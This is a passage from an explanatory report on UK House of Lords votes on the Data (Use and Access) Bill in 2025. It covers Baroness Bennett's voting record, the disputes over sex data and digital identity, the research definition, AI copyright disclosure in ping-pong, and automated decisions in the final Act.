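- one peer each from Plaid Cymru, the Ulster Unionists and the Democratic Unionists.

Against them were 109 Labour peers, one crossbencher and two non-affiliated members. Jenny Jones, the other Green, is on neither list.

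No Liberal Democrat is on either list. Nobody gave a reason in the debate, but Clement-Jones's speech suggests that the party may have agreed with the principles without wanting them in this Bill. He supported them and hoped to see them at the start of a future AI Bill, but was baffled to find them in this one. He thought data protection law might already cover them and that a second set could confuse the regulator.

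The amendment needed 34 more votes to pass. The Liberal Democrats had well over 34 peers, so they could have changed the result, but enough of them may not have still been in the building. Nearly 400 peers had voted in a division on scientific research three hours earlier, and only 191 voted in this one.

### What the vote shows about Bennett

Bennett voted for Amendment 26 to write the five principles into the law on automated decisions, against the government's wishes, but this does not show that she opposed Clause 80. Most of those who voted with her were Conservatives, and Lord Markham, who co-sponsored the amendment, had told the House at Second Reading that his party supported the government's position on automated decisions. A peer could vote for the amendment because she thought Clause 80 dangerous, or because she supported the clause and wanted to add principles to it.

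The Labour votes are another reason for caution. Lord Davies of Brixton had criticised the loss of the general prohibition on automated decisions, and Lord Stevenson of Balmacara had suggested putting similar AI principles into the Bill, but both voted against the amendment. Colville, who spoke in favour of it, is not listed as voting either way.

Bennett was not following a large party's line, so her vote is probably better evidence of her own view than the votes of large-party peers are of theirs. It is consistent with her 2024 speech on the earlier Bill, but that speech was mainly about having a human in the loop, which Amendment 26 did not mention. Amendments 28 and 36 were closer to her argument, but their sponsors never put them to a vote, so peers who wanted stronger human involvement could not vote for it that evening.

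## Votes on public data, the exchange between the Houses, and the Act

Apart from her vote for Amendment 26, Bennett voted in seven Lords divisions on the Bill. She voted Content each time, against the government. Five of the seven divisions were about AI developers' use of copyright works, and none was about automated decisions.

The table gives the results in order. "Not listed" means Bennett's name is on neither side of the official list, UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025). "Not shown" marks three divisions for which Church in Parliament's *Votes* (2025) gives the totals and the bishops' votes but no other names.

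| Date and division | Proposal | Mover | Result | Bennett | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 January, 1 | Check how reliably public bodies establish personal data | Lucas | Carried, 205–159 | Not shown | Church in Parliament |
| 21 January, 2 | Lay the digital identity rules before Parliament | Clement-Jones | Lost, 87–157 | Content | UK Parliament |
| 21 January, 3 | Cyber-security guidance for users of the underground map | Camrose | Carried, 186–162 | Not listed | UK Parliament |
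| 21 January, 4 | Public-interest test for scientific research | Colville | Carried, 258–138 | Content | UK Parliament |
| 28 January, 1 | Report on the ICO's enforcement of new copyright duties | Kidron | Carried, 145–126 | Content | UK Parliament |
| 28 January, 2 | Data dictionary | Lucas | Carried, 120–105 | Not listed | UK Parliament |
| 5 February, 1 | Remove a defence for making fake intimate images | Owen | Carried, 318–130 | Not shown | Church in Parliament |
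| 5 February, 2 | Let courts imprison people for the same offence | Owen | Carried, 302–132 | Not shown | Church in Parliament |
| 12 May, 1 | Define "sex data" in the digital identity clause | Camrose | Carried, 200–183 | Not listed | UK Parliament |
| 12 May, 3 | Make AI developers disclose the works they use (49B) | Kidron | Carried, 272–125 | Content | UK Parliament |
| 12 May, 4 | Define "sex data" in the data dictionary clause | Camrose | Carried, 164–152 | Not listed | UK Parliament |
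| 19 May, 1 | A simpler disclosure duty (49D) | Kidron | Carried, 289–118 | Content | UK Parliament |
| 2 June, 1 | A ministerial statement and draft Bill on disclosure (49F) | Kidron | Carried, 242–116 | Content | UK Parliament |
| 4 June, 1 | Insist on 49F | Kidron | Carried, 221–116 | Content | UK Parliament |

Jenny Jones, the other Green peer, voted with Bennett in all seven votes. The table does not include Division 2 on 12 May, which was probably on a new version of Colville's research amendment.

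### Digital identity, the underground map and research

Clement-Jones's Amendment 7 concerned the "trust framework", the rules that digital identity providers must follow to join the government's register. Ministers write these rules, and the amendment would have made them lay the framework before Parliament. It did not require a vote, so peers and MPs could have criticised the rules but would have had no new power to block them. The amendment failed largely because most Conservatives did not vote. Two voted for it, while 170 voted for their own front bench's amendment in the next division.

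That amendment, from Camrose, required ministers to issue cyber-security guidance to organisations before they could receive information from the national map of pipes and cables. Neither Green is on the list, nor is any Liberal Democrat. Bennett voted in the divisions before and after it, so she may well have been in the building. The Lords do not record abstentions, so it is unclear why she is not listed.

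With Amendment 14, Colville wanted to limit the Bill's definition of scientific research to research "conducted in the public interest". The definition covered commercial as well as academic work, and data protection law gives researchers easier terms for reusing personal data. Without the limit, a company that develops a product from its customers' data might describe the work as research and claim those terms.

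When the Lords returned to the subject in May, the minister replied that anything not already counted as scientific research would not count under the Bill. According to Parallel Parliament, the minister added that the government had tightened the definition with a test of reasonableness. This is a fair answer to the fear that the Bill widened the category, but a weaker one to Colville, because work can reasonably count as scientific and still benefit only the company that pays for it. Bennett's vote for Colville's test fits her argument on the 2023–24 Bill that more data should be available for the public good.

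### The Lucas amendments and records of sex

Lord Lucas, a Conservative, won two votes in January on the quality of public data. A digital identity provider may check a person's claims about herself against a public body's records, and the check is reliable only if the records are accurate. Lucas's amendment to Clause 28 dealt with whether public bodies had reliably established the "personal data attributes" they held. His Amendment 67 added a data dictionary, which defines each item of data so that bodies exchanging it interpret it the same way.

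The debate focused on sex, although neither proposal singled it out. Sex Matters, which campaigns for law and policy to treat sex as biological, published a briefing for peers before Report stage. A transgender woman can change the sex marker on her passport with a doctor's letter, without a gender recognition certificate, the document through which the law recognises a change of gender. An "F" on a passport may therefore mean that the holder was born female, is a transgender woman with a certificate, or is a transgender woman without one. Users of a digital identity service that copied the "F" could not tell which of these applied.

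People who wanted a single definition argued that some users need to know a person's sex. Hospitals interpret certain test results by sex, and some services admit only women. Clear records can also help transgender patients, since a transgender man whose doctor has registered him as male may not get an automatic invitation to cervical screening. But a record that states sex at birth can harm transgender people by revealing that they are transgender to an employer or landlord who has no need to know their sex. Hospitals can also ask patients about their bodies directly, without a rule that covers every digital identity check.

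The January wording did not settle the disagreement between these positions, because it did not specify what a reliable record of sex would contain. The Commons removed that wording from the Bill in their Amendment 32 and the data dictionary in Amendment 52. In April 2025, between the January votes and the Bill's return to the Lords, the Supreme Court ruled that "sex" in the Equality Act 2010 means biological sex. The court was interpreting that Act and did not set a rule for how every public body should keep its records.

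On 12 May Camrose proposed new wording that replaced "personal data attributes" with "sex data". Under this wording, such data would count as reliable only if public bodies collected it as male or female according to sex at birth. They could also record an "acquired gender" where data protection law and the Gender Recognition Act 2004 allowed it, but only as it appeared on a certificate.

Under Camrose's wording, "female" would not have been reliable sex data about a transgender woman who had changed her passport but had no gender recognition certificate. If she obtained a certificate, a public body could add "female" as her acquired gender, but it would still record her sex as "male". Anyone who saw both entries would know that she was transgender. The wording allowed acquired gender to be recorded only where the law permitted it, but did not attach the same condition to sex at birth. It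 gave users a clear definition but would have greatly reduced transgender people's privacy, even for those whose change of gender the law already recognised.

The Lords accepted the sex-data wording for Clause 28 by 17 votes and for the data dictionary by 12. The Liberal Democrats decided both results by mostly staying away. Fifty-three of them voted on copyright that day, but only three voted on the Clause 28 amendment and five on the data dictionary amendment. Bennett and Jones also voted on copyright but on neither sex-data amendment. Their votes could not have changed either result, and their absence does not show whether they supported or opposed the wording.

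MPs rejected Camrose's wording on 14 May. Beyond the Vote's *Data (Use and Access) Bill CCLM* (2025), a page on a site that tracks parliamentary votes, gives 371 to 98 on Clause 28, and the site gives 366 to 98 on the data dictionary. TheyWorkForYou's *Data (Use and Access) Bill CCLM* (2025) counts slightly fewer MPs on the government's side in the first vote, as does the site's count for the second, but the differences are too small to matter. The next day's motion paper, House of Lords' *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025), lists a motion from Baroness Jones asking peers to give up their version of the data dictionary. Peers let both proposals drop.

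### The copyright dispute

AI developers train models on large collections of text, images and music, much of it copied from the web. UK copyright law generally requires the owner's permission for copying, with an exception for non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government began consulting on a wider exception that would cover commercial AI unless the owner opted out. Many writers, musicians and publishers objected.

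On 28 January the Lords passed Kidron's Amendment 44A, which was in effect a vote on her whole set of copyright amendments. The set required the operators of AI models and web crawlers (programs that collect pages automatically) to comply with UK copyright law and reveal what they had taken. Amendment 44A itself sounds administrative in the official summary. It required the regulator's annual report to assess how well the Information Commissioner had performed duties under "Enforcement", one of the new clauses in the set. Bennett voted for it, as did four Labour peers who defied their party.

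On 27 February 2025, Bennett also asked a question in the Lords about copyright and AI, separately from the proceedings on the Bill.

The Commons removed Kidron's clauses. On 7 May MPs also accepted an amendment from the minister Chris Bryant that added copyright works and the development of AI systems to the Bill's formal title, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]: Title* (2025). By then the Bill required the government to report on the use of copyright works in AI, but it did not require AI developers to disclose anything.

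The first round, on 12 and 14 May, concerned Kidron's Amendment 49B, which would have required ministers to make regulations within 12 months. Any business offering an AI model that had a significant number of UK users, or was aimed at them, would have had to publish information about the text and data it used. The regulations would have given copyright owners a way to identify every work of theirs in that material. Developers would also have had to name their crawlers and state each one's purpose and the company responsible for it. Ministers could have backed the rules with financial penalties and adapted them for small companies.

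The case for disclosure is strong because a novelist who does not know that a company has copied her book cannot ask for payment or sue. But identifying every work would have been difficult for developers, since a training collection may contain billions of web pages with no record of who owns them. The Commons rejected 49B by 297 votes to 168, according to Beyond the Vote.

Beyond the Vote reports that, on the same day, MPs rejected 43B, the Lords' new text on scientific research, by 304 to 68. The much larger vote in favour of 49B helps explain why peers kept fighting over copyright but dropped the research test. Ministers made a partial concession to the Lords on the underground map, offering a version of Camrose's guidance that was addressed to the map's users and also covered Northern Ireland.

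The second round took place on 19 and 22 May. Kidron proposed a shorter duty, Amendment 49D, which no longer required a means of finding every individual work or the details of each crawler. Developers would have had to give copyright owners "clear, relevant, accurate and accessible information" that let them identify the use of their works and how the developer had obtained them. Enforcement became optional, and the deadline for draft regulations moved to six months after the government published its report on copyright and AI.

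This was her largest majority, 171, and 18 Labour peers voted with her. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbencher and professor of engineering, had supported Kidron in January but voted against her in all four divisions from May onwards.

MPs rejected 49D on 22 May. Peter Kyle, the Technology Secretary, thought it was not comprehensive enough, according to Beyond the Vote's summary of his speech. He promised working groups on transparency, licensing and technical standards, followed by separate legislation on AI and copyright. Dealing with these questions together makes some sense, because what developers must disclose depends partly on what they must license. But 49D would still have let ministers design a wider system, since it was to follow the government's report and left the details to them. Unlike the amendment, Kyle's promise had no date that a court or Parliament could enforce.

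**Third round, 2 to 4 June.** By June Kidron was asking for duties on ministers alone. Amendment 49F gave the Secretary of State three months from the publication of the report to make a statement to the Commons. The statement had to cover:

- the scale of copyright infringement by AI developers and their suppliers;
- its effect on the economy and on copyright owners;
- its effect on small UK companies competing with developers that infringed;
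- whether existing powers were adequate.

On the same day, the government would have had to publish a draft Bill requiring disclosure, for committees in both Houses to examine. This was a large concession, because a draft Bill changes no law and the government could have published one and then done nothing more. The Commons still rejected it by 317 to 185, according to Beyond the Vote's *Motion to Disagree with the Lords in their Amendment 49F* (2025).

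The next day Kidron asked the Lords to insist on 49F without offering a new text. This was riskier, because a Bill falls if each House insists on its position and neither proposes an alternative. Baroness Benjamin, a Liberal Democrat, told peers that the government's failure to see the damage to the creative industries had broken her heart, as Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* (2025) records. The Lords insisted by 221 to 116.

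Kidron's majority fell, however, from 171 on 19 May to 126 on 2 June and 105 on 4 June, mainly because fewer Conservatives and crossbenchers voted with her. Conservative support fell from 156 votes on 12 May to 83 on 4 June, while Liberal Democrat turnout stayed about the same. Bennett voted with Kidron in every round, but the division lists do not record her reasons.

The dispute ended on 11 June, when the Lords considered the Bill for the last time. The Act requires the government to publish an economic impact assessment and a report on copyright and AI within nine months of its passing, with a progress statement after six months. It contains none of the duties Kidron proposed for developers and does not require the government to publish a draft Bill.

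### Automated decisions in the Act

Automated decisions were never in dispute between the Houses. In ping-pong, each House considers only the points on which the other has disagreed with it or changed its text. The Lords had defeated Amendment 26 and passed no other amendment to tighten Clause 80 against the government's wishes, so the Commons had none to reverse. Peers argued about copyright for four weeks, and the new rules on automated decisions went through without another vote in the Lords.

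The Bill received Royal Assent on 19 June 2025, and Clause 80 became section 80 of the Act. The Act left ministers to choose when the section would take effect, and it came into force on 5 February 2026.

The Act still does not state how much a person must do for their involvement in a decision to count as meaningful. A council therefore relies heavily on the ICO's guidance to judge whether an employee's check of a benefits decision is enough. The code of practice that Vallance had promised was not part of the Act and needed separate regulations.
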